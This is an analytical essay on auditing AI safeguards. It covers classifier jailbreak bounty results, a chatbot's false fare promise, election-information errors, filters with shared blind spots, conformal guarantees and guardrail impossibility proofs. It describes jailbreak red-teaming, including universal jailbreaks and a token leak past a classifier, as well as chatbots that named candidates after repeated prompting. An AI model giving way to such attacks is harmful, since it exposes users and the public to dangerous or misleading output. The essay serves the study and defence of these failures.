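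The paper's main figures come from two versions of this system. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the first, a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past a model's safeguards on nearly every question in a field. Participants tried to get answers to ten weapons questions. After more than 3,000 hours by Anthropic's estimate, no report answered all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable as a product.

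The second version had smaller classifiers and a constitution about chemical weapons. In automated tests, 86% of attacks succeeded without the classifiers and fewer than 5% succeeded with them. On 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. They also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. This version was practical, but only the first version had withstood 3,000 hours of human attacks.

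One participant in the first test seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a programming error that let users receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. A log of verdicts would have shown the classifier working correctly. An auditor could have found the leak only by comparing when each answer was flagged with the text the user received.

### Newer figures

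Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe the successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Its first stage is a probe, a simple formula applied to the guarded model's internal numerical states as the model writes, which takes almost no compute. The probe checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a separate classifier. The team also had people attack a system of the 2025 type and two intermediate designs. They counted an attack as revealing a serious vulnerability if it produced answers with at least half as much detail as an unguarded model's on more than five of the target questions.

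| Design | Serious holes per million attempts | Traffic refused | Computing cost, 2025 design = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer (2025) | 19 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap classifier, then a stronger one | 9 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then a classifier (2026) | 5 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The new system's lower cost is much better established than its improved security. Attackers found one serious hole in it in about 198,000 attempts. At the 2025 design's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, but there would still have been about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The fall in refusals is also smaller than it looks in the paper's introduction, which compares the new system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025. In the team's comparison, the 2025 design's refusal rate was only 0.073%.

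These still seem to be the most recent detailed figures. *Exstill* (2026), a November paper on chip design that reviews how the leading laboratories screen traffic, gives the same 0.05% for Anthropic and reports that screening uses roughly 1% of Anthropic's computing. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), about Google's models, discusses the same arrangement, in which probes that need little computing run before classifiers that need more.

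Defences that look strong on a fixed set of tests generally do much worse against attackers who adapt to them. Experts working outside Anthropic's bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third design in the table, although this took a lot of effort. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* describes a mathematical proof that every finite set of guardrails can be defeated by some prompt.

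None of these results show how often the methods miss violations in everyday use. Anthropic measured refusals on real traffic but measured misses only in tests, because nobody knows how many harmful requests real traffic contains. As with the lender's filter, the log doesn't identify the misses. For about 94.5% of traffic, it can contain only the probe's score, because the stronger classifier never ran.

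A check can also finish after the answer has gone out. According to *Exstill*, OpenAI sometimes runs its slower reasoning classifier asynchronously so that users don't have to wait for it. An auditor couldn't detect a late verdict from a log that shows only that the check ran, without the times of the answer and the verdict.

### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the date on their ticket. It also linked to a page on the airline's site that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets for 1,630.36 Canadian dollars, and Air Canada refused him the reduced fare.

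In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website.

The tribunal held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, so the airline lost because it had not taken reasonable care, not simply because its chatbot was wrong. A company that had tested its chatbot and measured a low error rate might have had a better defence. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, so it may not have been a language model, but the same problem applies to language models.

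Most filters would have passed the reply because it was polite, on topic, and contained nothing that a classifier for harmful content would flag. Preference training might even encourage such replies, since people tend to like a helpful answer unless they look up the policy. No check would have failed, so the system would not have retried. A filter could have caught the error by comparing the reply with the company's own pages and blocking any claim they contradicted. Such a check can also make mistakes, particularly if a language model does the comparing, and it can't catch errors in the pages themselves.

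A screenshot taken by the customer, Moffatt, was the main evidence of what the chatbot had said. If the airline had kept transcripts and dated copies of its policy pages, an auditor could have compared them and counted how many other people had received the same advice. A log of only the filter's verdicts would have shown that the answer passed. Even full transcripts would not identify customers who flew because of the false promise but never filed a claim.

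Missing records can also hurt the company. Air Canada offered no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been, although it was in the best position to know. The tribunal inferred that this evidence would not have helped the airline and accepted the customer's figure of $380 a flight.

### Which safeguards were running?

The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots before the US midterms, using common Google searches as questions (*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, 2026). In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. One in three answers from Claude was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four from Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten from ChatGPT.

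Other tests that autumn also found many errors. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported a study that found an error rate of nearly a third, but the study counted incomplete answers as well as outdated ones. The Washington Post had six chatbots write more than 3,000 voter guides. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's partnerships with suppliers of trusted election data had not prevented significant errors.

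NPR covered the seven-chatbot test in November (McQue, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, 2026). Anthropic replied that the researchers had run part of the test through an API, which lets other companies' software use a model, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit responded that it had checked Claude's API responses against its web responses and found them comparable, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026).

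Anthropic's explanation is plausible because some of its safeguards exist in only one interface. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Claude's elections data integration* (2026) describes a banner on Claude.ai that directs people who ask about registration or polling places to a nonpartisan voting service. A program that uses the API may never display this banner. Web search may also differ between interfaces, since Anthropic warns that Claude won't automatically have information about recent developments but can look it up when search is enabled.

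But the banner doesn't correct the answer beneath it. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) concludes that the company's safeguards pointed people to reliable sources, which can be true even if many of the accompanying answers were wrong.

Someone who reads a false registration deadline can't tell from the answer alone whether search was off or found an old page. A useful record would therefore list every safeguard that should have applied to the answer, with either its verdict or the reason it didn't run. If search ran, the record should also include the pages it returned and their dates. Many logs contain an entry only when a filter objects, so when there is no entry, an auditor can't tell whether the filter approved the answer, crashed or was never installed.

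The invented lender could easily make this kind of mistake. Its staff might test a model in the vendor's chat app, find that it never mentions an applicant's religion, and then connect their own software to the API, which lacks some of the safeguards behind that behaviour. The test results would be accurate for the chat app, but a different system writes the letters.

### Long conversations

A safeguard can also weaken while it is in use. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards are more reliable in short conversations, because parts of the model's safety training may degrade in long ones. ChatGPT might correctly refer someone to a suicide hotline when they first mention wanting to die, but many messages later give an answer that its training should have prevented. OpenAI also says that its classifiers sometimes fail to block such answers,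 usually because they rate the content as less serious than it is.

According to the news site The Decoder, OpenAI has since claimed that an updated GPT-5 was over 95% reliable in longer and more difficult conversations, which could still mean a failure rate of up to 5%. In May 2026, OpenAI announced further changes to help ChatGPT notice risks that emerge over time (*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*).

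NPR's reporters saw a milder version when they asked five chatbots whom to vote for in New York. All five declined at first, but after two or three prompts, four gave lists of candidates. Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, told NPR that a rule against recommending candidates "has to work every time".

Tests made up of single questions miss this kind of failure. Much longer tests can miss it too, because real use differs from them. OpenAI monitored a limited release of an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods and found unwanted behavior that its evaluations had not captured. It paused access while it wrote new tests.

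A safeguard can weaken over the course of a conversation, but an auditor can see this only if the company stores each conversation whole and in order. An auditor who samples single messages will find some correct refusals and some bad answers, with no way to connect them. Even a complete log won't show why the safeguard failed. Someone could investigate by rerunning the last message many times, with and without the earlier ones. If the bad answer appears only with the full history, the length or content of the conversation probably mattered. When a classifier underestimates the danger, the log shows a low score and a pass, so the auditor has to read the text to find the error.

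### Shared blind spots

Companies often respond to such failures by adding another filter. If the lender added a second filter that also caught 95% of violations, and the two filters made their mistakes independently, the number of violations missed each year, out of 20,000, would fall from 1,000 to 50.

But suppose 4% of the violations rely on the name of the applicant's school, and neither filter had any examples of this in its training data. Both miss all of these. Each also misses about 1% of the other violations, which brings its total to the same 5% as before. The share that both miss is now

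$$0.04 + 0.96\left(\frac{0.01}{0.96}\right)^2 \approx 0.0401$$

so 802 violations get through. A third filter with the same gap would reduce this to 800, and no number of further ones would reduce it any more.

Real filters fall between these extremes. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) tested filters on incoming prompts, alone and in combination. Three of them cut attackers' success by 54.0%, 70.1% and 79.9% when used alone. If their errors had been independent, the three together would have cut it by 97.2%. The actual cut was 94.2%, so about twice as many attacks succeeded as would have with independent errors. A fourth filter cut success by only 19.2% alone, but adding it raised the combined cut to 95.4%, almost exactly the gain expected if its errors were independent of the others'. It also increased the loss on the paper's measure of usefulness from 9.9% to 11.5%.

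The input a filter examines seems to matter a great deal. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe and a classifier worked better together than two classifiers did, and ranked attacks less similarly. Both classifiers read text, whereas the probe reads the internal states of the model writing it. For the lender, a filter that checks which facts the model received might therefore add more than another filter that reads the finished letter.

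In the log, a violation that both filters miss has two passes beside it, which looks like stronger evidence of compliance than one. An auditor who tries to be clever about this can get an even worse answer. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in a second, and an auditor could use the overlap between two filters in the same way. With the shared blind spot, each filter catches 19,000 violations, and 18,802 of these are the same ones. The formula for the total gives

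$$\frac{19{,}000 \times 19{,}000}{18{,}802} \approx 19{,}200$$

Together the filters caught 19,198 violations, so the auditor would conclude that about two had got through, when in fact 802 had. The method assumes that the filters' errors are independent, and the auditor could not tell from the log that this assumption was false. The auditor would have to test for the blind spot directly, for instance by changing only the school on a set of applications and checking whether the decisions change.

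### False alarms

Filters also harm people by refusing harmless requests, and this affects some users more than others. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers' extra refusals were more noticeable for chemistry questions, so the average increase of 0.38 percentage points understates the effect on a chemistry student. At the later refusal rate of 0.05%, a service that handled 100 million exchanges a day would refuse 50,000 of them. Some of those would be real attempts at misuse, but the rate alone doesn't show how many.

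In the election test, 32% of responses to Spanish-language questions about voting were a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. Innovating for the Public Good counted these outcomes together, so the gap isn't all due to safeguards, but any of them leaves a voter without the information they need, such as the registration deadline.

The lender's filter wrongly blocks 9,800 compliant drafts a year. For example, a draft might approve a loan to an imam and mention his steady salary from a mosque, and the filter might block it because of the word "mosque". If a loan officer then reviews the draft, the imam waits longer than other applicants, and the lender may miss its 30-day deadline for notifying him. If the model tries again instead, the second draft might refuse him, because the same application can produce different decisions. He would then have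 lost the loan because a filter meant to prevent religious discrimination blocked a mention of his workplace.

An auditor can find false alarms more easily than missed violations. About a third of the drafts that the lender's filter blocks comply with the rule, so reading a few hundred blocked drafts would be enough to show who is being blocked and for what. This works only if the lender kept the text of the blocked drafts.

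Refusals that come from preference training are harder to find because the log records them as ordinary answers, not as filter blocks. An auditor would have to search the answers for refusals and then judge which of the requests were legitimate. The log also can't show what happened to people who gave up after a refusal, including whether they found the answer elsewhere.

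## Can statistics say anything about one particular decision?

Before the lender can rely on a low failure rate, it has to show that the rate is low. For very low rates, this takes an enormous amount of testing.

### The rule of three

Suppose the lender draws $n$ of its released letters at random, has experts check them and finds no violations. The true rate $p$ may still be above zero, because the sample may have missed the bad letters. If each letter independently breaks the rule with probability $p$, the chance that all $n$ are clean is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance at 5% gives the highest rate that a clean result leaves reasonably plausible:

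$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If $n$ trials produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The approximation works because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small.

So 300 clean letters support a claim of "below 1%", and 3,000 support "below 0.1%". A bound of one in a million requires three million clean letters. The lender takes about three years to produce that many, and one reader spending three minutes on each would need 83 years of work to check them. A single violation raises the requirement to about 4.7 million. If the model company updates the model before the count is finished, the count starts again.

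The lender would fail long before that, because about one in 970 of its released letters breaks the rule. Readers would find about three violations in a random sample of 3,000 released letters, assuming they recognised them.

### What testing cannot show

The classic argument about very low failure rates comes from Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They considered software for aircraft, trains and power plants, and asked what a test without a single failure proves. For an observer with no prior opinion about a program that has run for $t_0$ hours without failing, the chance that it runs for another $t$ hours is

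$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

After a program has run for 1,000 hours without failure, it has an even chance of failing within the next 1,000. For an even chance of a billion more hours without failure, someone would have to watch it run perfectly for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

Fixing faults as they appear doesn't close the gap. In one command-and-control system, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Common faults show up first, so later fixes remove rarer faults and improve reliability less.

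Littlewood and Strigini also considered other evidence. If a developer's last $n$ projects all succeeded, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one succeeds is $(n+1)/(n+2)$, so ten successes still leave a 1 in 12 chance of failure. A mathematical proof applies to a formal description of the program, which may not match the program's surroundings. Combining this evidence helps, but not by the several orders of magnitude required.

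They recommended relying less on the software. Engineers can put the critical functions into separate, simple subsystems, change proven designs gradually, and arrange the surroundings so that safety doesn't depend on nearly perfect code. The researchers also cite British nuclear guidelines that forbid assuming safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. A lender that followed this advice would give refused applicants a quick appeal to a person instead of trying to prove that its filter almost never fails.

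The argument is about extreme rates. Testing can support a claim of one in a thousand, if the claim is true, because one person can read 3,000 letters in about a month.

### How conformal prediction works

The rule of three measures an existing system. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing in the late 1990s, starts from a target error rate and finds a setting that achieves it. Suppose the lender's model estimates applicants' monthly income from their documents, and the lender wants a range that contains the true figure 90% of the time.

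1. The lender takes 99 past applicants whose income it has verified. This is the calibration set, and the model must not have trained on it.
2. It notes how far off the model was for each applicant and sorts the errors from smallest to largest.
3. It takes the 90th error on the list, say €140.
4. For each new applicant, it reports the model's estimate plus or minus €140.

The new applicant's error is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This works for a bad model too, although the range will be wider.

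Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the method to other errors, which can include a filter's missed violations. The lender would collect $n$ drafts that it knows break the rule and count the number $m$ that the filter misses at each threshold. To keep the miss rate at or below $\alpha$, it would choose the highest threshold for which

$$\frac{m+1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

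The extra 1 in the numerator counts the next violation as a miss. With 199 known violations and a limit of 5%, the filter may miss up to 9 of them. The next violating draft then has at most a 5% chance of getting through.

Even if the filter misses nothing, $1/(n+1)$ must not exceed $\alpha$. A limit of one in a million therefore requires at least 999,999 known violations, and the lender's model produces only 20,000 a year. With fewer than 999,999, the filter can meet the limit only by blocking every draft.

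### What the guarantee assumes

The ranking argument requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally likely. A new model version, a different mix of applicants, or attackers who adapt to the filter can break this assumption.

In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) set thresholds on one dataset and used them on another where the model's own error rate was above the target. The error rate among released answers exceeded the target in 14 of 16 such transfers. A monitor that received the correct answer after each case certified none of the 16, but the lender rarely learns the correct answer.

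*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) makes explicit that the guarantee also averages over calibration sets. When Angelopoulos and colleagues set a 10% limit on the share of each gut polyp that an image program could miss, the average share missed over 1,000 random splits of the data was 9.87%. The standard deviation was 1.14 percentage points, so many individual splits exceeded 10%. The lender has only one calibration set, and its results with that set may exceed the limit.

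A stricter method gives confidence about the threshold the lender actually chose. To be 95% confident that its true miss rate is below 5%, the lender could accept only 4 misses in 199 instead of 9, and even fewer if it tried many thresholds.

### Language models that decline to answer

In *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, Dong and Shinnou (2026) used the stricter method to decide whether a model should answer a question or abstain. They sampled ten answers to each question and measured how much their meanings varied. The system answered only if the variation was below a threshold. They set the threshold on half the questions and tested it on the other half, repeating this for 100 random splits. The table gives some of their results on general-knowledge questions.

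| Model | Errors if it always answers | Target | Errors among answers given | Questions answered | Splits with no usable threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.8% | 5% | 4.0% | 62% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.3% | 10% | 8.6% | 52% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.3% | 5% | 3.8% | 24% | 34 |
| Vicuna-7B | 16.9% | 5% | 5.7% | 30% | 99 |

These are small, old models, and a better one would answer more questions. But the method lowers the error rate only by leaving questions unanswered. It can't make a model more accurate, and sometimes it finds no threshold.

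On another set of questions, the procedure certified a threshold for Vicuna-13B at the 5% target in only 14 of 100 splits, and the error rate in those 14 averaged 5.5%. The theorem permits this because it limits how often the procedure certifies a bad threshold across all splits, including the 86 in which it certified nothing. Someone who saw only the 14 certificates would have been misled. An examiner should therefore ask how many calibration attempts failed before the lender got the certificate in the file.

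The same statistics can also be used to select a guardrail that returns "block" or "allow" without a score. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, had a program write many versions of a guardrail's instructions and tested each on held-out attacks. They kept only versions whose miss rate was below the target with high confidence, and required more confidence for each version when they tested more versions. On four datasets, the selected guardrails stayed within their targets. The proof again assumes that future attacks resemble those in the test.

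### Guarantees on average

All of these guarantees are marginal, which means they hold on average over cases. A conditional guarantee would hold for each kind of case separately. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, explain the difference with a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower patients' blood pressure. Her ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25, as long as she did better with older patients. The 95% figure therefore wouldn't tell a 24-year-old how reliable the doctor's ranges are for patients that age. Likewise, the filter could have a 5% miss rate overall but a much higher one for school names.

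The meaning of an average also depends on which cases it includes. *CORA* (2026) describes a safeguard for AI agents that operate a phone, with a setting meant to ensure that on average no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful. This rate is the number of harmful actions the agent carries out divided by the number of actions it proposes, including those the safeguard stops. If the safeguard stops half of the proposed actions, up to 2% of the actions carried out could be harmful.

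### Why an individual guarantee is out of reach

No useful method can guarantee, whatever the data look like, a range that has a 90% chance of being right for this particular applicant. Earlier work by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman proved this, and Barber and colleagues restate the result. Any method with this guarantee must give ranges of infinite average width for almost every applicant whose exact details don't recur. In the income example, it would have to report that the applicant might earn any amount.

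The lender has never seen this exact file before. A good record on other files can't rule out an error on this one unless we assume something about how the model's errors vary between files.

Barber and colleagues then considered a weaker guarantee: 95% accuracy for every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population, without anyone naming the groups in advance. A crude way to achieve this is to make the method wrong for at most 0.5% of everyone. Then, even if all the errors fall on one tenth of the population, the method is wrong for at most 5% of that tenth. In general, to keep the error rate within $\alpha$ for every group with a share of at least $\delta$, this approach needs an overall error rate of at most $\alpha\delta$. Their main theorem shows that, if no exact set of details recurs, no method can provide the guarantee with ranges much narrower than this approach requires.

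The crude way would require a lot of data from the lender. To limit misses to 5% in every group that makes up 1% of violations, the lender would need an overall miss limit of 0.05%. That takes at least 1,999 known violations, and with exactly that many, the filter would have to catch all of them.

Methods can approach an individual guarantee as the data grow if similar applicants have similar error rates. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) surveys later research, which has mostly relaxed the goal or added assumptions. But in the March case, the examiner suspects that changing only the school would change the decision, so assuming that similar files get similar treatment would take for granted what is in dispute.

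The impossibility result also doesn't apply to details that recur exactly. If the lender replaced letters and documents with a form that had only a few possible combinations of answers, it could calibrate separately for each combination. It would still have only an error rate for people who gave the same answers.

### Groups and referrals

A lender can get a guarantee for each group if it names the groups in advance and calibrates each one separately, but this takes a lot of data. If the lender spread its 199 known violations over ten types of loan, most types would have about 20, and at a limit of 5% the filter would have to catch all of them. For a type with 18 or fewer, the lender would have to block every draft. The lender would also have to think of the right groups. It would be unlikely to calibrate by school unless it already suspected that schools mattered, and the data protection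 rules on religion make the most relevant grouping the hardest to use.

Referring uncertain cases to a person is the other remedy. Kotte gives the least that a system must refer. Suppose its overall error rate is $\mu$, the target is $\alpha$, and the system withholds a share $a$ of its answers. At best, every answer it withholds is wrong, so $\mu \le \alpha(1-a) + a$, and therefore

$$a \ge \frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

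A large model that got 24% of its answers wrong when picking out names in text would have to withhold at least 15.6% of its answers to lower its error rate to 10%. In practice, systems have to withhold more, because they can't identify exactly which answers are wrong. Kotte tried 716 combinations of model, task, confidence score and target error rate, with targets from 5% to 20%. The best of three methods could certify only 80 of them.

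The lender would have to refer at least about 900 letters a year to cut violations among released letters from about 0.1% to 0.01%, and 900 would be enough only if it knew which letters broke the rule. The filter has already passed all the released letters. If its scores gave no further information about which ones broke the rule, referring half the letters would leave the same violation rate among the other half.

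The uncertainty measure that Dong and Shinnou used treats a model as reliable when its answers agree, so it can miss an error the model makes consistently. If a model refused a loan applicant because of his school in all ten samples, the measure would rate the model as certain, and no loan officer would review the file.

### Would a 99.9% rate settle the March refusal?

Even a perfect individual guarantee would be a probability, and lawyers and philosophers have long argued about whether a probability can establish what happened in one case. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) starts with two versions of a case in which a bus causes harm. In the first, a witness who is right about 70% of the time says the bus belonged to the Blue Bus Company. In the second, there is no witness, but the company owns 70% of the buses in the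 area. The probability is the same in both, but courts accept the witness's testimony and typically refuse to hold the company liable on its market share alone.

Convicting someone on a percentage alone seems wrong even when the percentage is very high. For example, if 1,000 people attend a stadium event and only 10 of them bought tickets, each spectator is 99% likely to have sneaked in.

In a 1986 essay, the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that the two kinds of evidence differ because the colour of the bus helps cause what the witness says but has no effect on the company's market share. Enoch and colleagues reject the causal theory of knowledge behind Thomson's account and ask instead whether the court would have reached the same finding had it been false. If the bus had belonged to another company, the witness would probably have said so, but the market share would have been the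 same. They therefore call the witness's testimony sensitive. People also want to know why a witness was wrong, whereas a wrong bet on market share needs no explanation.

About 99.9% of the lender's released letters comply with the rule. That figure would be practically the same if the March letter were a violation, so on its own it resembles the market share. The filter's verdict on the March draft is better evidence, more like the witness's, because the filter checked that draft and catches 95% of violations. But if the model refused the applicant because of his school, the filter would probably have passed the draft anyway, so its verdict is very weak evidence about the examiner's suspicion. Rerunning the application many times with a different school would test whether the school affected the decision.

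Whether the law should care about sensitivity is a separate question. Enoch and colleagues ask readers whether they would choose for their children a legal system that convicts only when the court knows that the accused is guilty, or one that convicts fewer innocent people. They think that accuracy should come first and that choosing the former system would be a kind of fetishism. They defend the distrust of statistics by appealing to incentives instead. A spectator has less reason to buy a ticket if the court would convict him whether or not he bought one. Similarly, if examiners cleared every letter because the lender's average was good, the lender would have little reason to investigate a complaint about any of them.

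Michael Pardo argues that the law should look for a different property, safety, which roughly means that the court could not easily have been wrong. In *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*, Enoch and Spectre (2019) defend their account against this argument but remain sceptical that theories of knowledge should determine legal policy at all.

Courts sometimes act on rates, as regulators routinely do. In *Kaminsky v. Hertz* (1980), a Michigan appeals court accepted as evidence against Hertz that the company owned 90% of the yellow trucks carrying its logo. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women had been harmed by a drug their mothers took during pregnancy, and nobody could tell which company had made the pills. California's Supreme Court therefore allowed manufacturers to pay in proportion to their market shares. According to Enoch and Fisher, such questions reach courts more and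 more often, and the case law seems inconsistent.

In the drug case, better evidence about each woman's pills no longer existed. An examiner who has the March file can often get better evidence by testing that application, and so has less excuse for relying on the average. If the file is missing or the test is inconclusive, a rate can still support a penalty against the lender. A regulator who knew that 1,000 of the year's letters broke the rule could fine the lender for all 1,000, even if the regulator couldn't tell the March applicant whether his letter was one of them.

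## Is a perfect filter possible?

If the lender could build a filter that never made a mistake, nobody would need to estimate its error rate. Two mathematical arguments from 2026 appear to show that such a filter is impossible, at least for some rules. Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) argues this for harmful prompts. Ahmed Amer, Loren Kinczel and Darrell Long argue it for forbidden outputs, and their argument is much more convincing.

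### Vassilev's theorem

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2026) concludes that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt (one written to get around a model's restrictions). If an organisation's policy blocks some prompts, the set of blocked prompts is infinite, because anyone can lengthen a blocked prompt, for example by adding a question about the weather and telling the model to ignore it.

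Vassilev represents guardrails as a checker $C(T,p)$, a program that returns 1 only if the statement $T$ is true and $p$ is a proof of it. According to the theorem, every checker has a blind spot. There is always a true statement $T$ for which

$$C(T,p) \neq 1 \quad \text{for every } p$$

This proof adapts Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, which implies that no finite set of rules can prove every true statement of mathematics. Vassilev follows a 1974 version by Gregory Chaitin, which relies on the length of computer programs. A short program can output the letter "a" a million times, but a million characters with no pattern need a program about as long as the text. The statement $T$ in the proof is "every algorithm that outputs $x$ is longer than $n$ bits", where $x$ is a blocked prompt.

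1. Only finitely many programs have $n$ bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since there are infinitely many blocked prompts, $T$ is true for infinitely many of them.
2. Now write a program that searches through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs. When the checker accepts a proof of $T$ for some prompt, the program outputs that prompt and stops.
3. This search program is short. Only the number $n$ changes from case to case, and writing it down takes about $\log_2 n$ bits. If $n$ is a billion, that is 30 bits plus a fixed amount of code.
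4. If the search ever succeeded, a program much shorter than $n$ bits would have output a prompt that supposedly needs a longer one. The search therefore never succeeds, and the checker can't prove any of the true statements from step 1.

The argument is valid, but it doesn't support Vassilev's conclusion that some prompts "will evade any policy". The checker fails to prove how long a program must be to print a certain prompt, but the policy already blocks that prompt. If a bank's chatbot accepts only ten pre-approved questions, no attacker can get an eleventh through, even though the theorem applies to its checker too. To show that harmful prompts get past a checker, Vassilev would need an unprovable truth of the form "the policy forbids $x$", and whether one exists depends on the policy.

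Vassilev also gives a version for real models, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length, but the same objection applies. Also, in one of the proof's two cases, the chosen statement is false for every blocked prompt, so it isn't an unprovable truth.

Vassilev's informal reasons for expecting evasion are more convincing. If a model accepts a million tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are $10^{5{,}000{,}000}$ possible prompts of that length, and nobody can test them all. Language is also ambiguous. "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks" could be a request for history, for academic cryptography or for instructions, and a filter may be unable to distinguish them.

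### NIST's announcement and advice

NIST announced the result in June 2026, claiming that some prompt will always be able to make an AI system ignore its rules. That claim goes well beyond the proof. In one statement in the announcement, Vassilev says more cautiously that some prompt can "potentially" defeat any defence, but even this depends on the step from program lengths to evasion.

Vassilev recommends that organisations have testers constantly look for new adversarial prompts, update their guardrails against what the testers find, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make a new attack require more resources than attackers have. This advice is sensible whether or not a perfect filter is possible, since experts have found universal jailbreaks even for some of Anthropic's strongest filters.

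Constant updating, however, makes evidence harder to collect. If the lender updated its filter every week, each version would release about 18,700 letters. Even if a review of all of them found no violations, the rule of three would only support a claim that the version's violation rate was below about one in 6,200 letters. An examiner would also have to find out which version was running on the day of the March refusal.

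### When an exact guard exists

In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long treat a language model as a program that turns a prompt and a random seed into a finite string of text. They call the model full if every finite string is a possible output. Their other definitions are:

- A policy is the set of outputs that a rule forbids.
- A guard is a program that reads a prompt and an output and always returns a verdict, either block or pass.
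- A sound guard blocks every forbidden output, a permissive guard passes every permitted one, and an exact guard does both.

A guard can easily be sound, by blocking everything, or permissive, by passing everything. Amer and colleagues prove that, for a full model, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some program can always determine in finite time whether the policy forbids a given string.

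An exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable. If the policy is decidable, the program that decides it can serve as the guard. Conversely, suppose someone has an exact guard and wants to know whether the policy forbids a certain string. They can run the model on one combination of prompt and seed after another until it outputs that string, which must happen eventually because the model can output any string. They then run the guard on the string and the prompt that produced it. An exact guard always gives the right verdict, so this procedure decides the policy.

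Every guard for an undecidable policy makes infinitely many mistakes. If a guard made only finitely many, an engineer could add a list of corrections and make it exact, which is impossible for an undecidable policy. A guard that blocks every forbidden output must therefore also block infinitely many permitted ones. Using a language model as the guard doesn't avoid this. A guard that makes random choices is wrong at least half the time on some output.

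The table gives examples on both sides of the line.

| The policy forbids | Decidable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Texts containing a phrase from a fixed list | Yes | A program can read the text once and look for the phrases |
| False statements about whole numbers that use only addition | Yes | A known procedure settles every such statement |
| False statements about whole numbers that use addition and multiplication | No | Gödel's theorem |
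| Programs that delete a file within their first million steps | Yes | Run the program for a million steps and watch |
| Programs that ever delete a file | No | Deciding this would solve the halting problem |

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do this in every case. Now take any program that deletes nothing and add a final instruction to delete a file. The new program deletes the file exactly when the original one stops, so a guard that could always predict the deletion would solve the halting problem.

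Amer and colleagues also consider a policy against messages that lead the recipient to do something harmful. Whether a message violates this policy is undecidable if the recipient carries out any program exactly as instructed, with unlimited time and memory. People don't behave like that, so the theorem doesn't cover human persuasion.

The lender's rule against refusals based on religion fits on neither side of the table, because it doesn't describe a set of letters. The same letter citing unstable income can be lawful for one applicant and unlawful for another, depending on what led to the refusal. The theorem applies only after someone has turned the rule into a set of forbidden outputs, and the result depends on which set they choose. If the lender banned every letter containing a word from a list of religious terms, a guard could enforce the ban exactly and still let the March refusal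 through.

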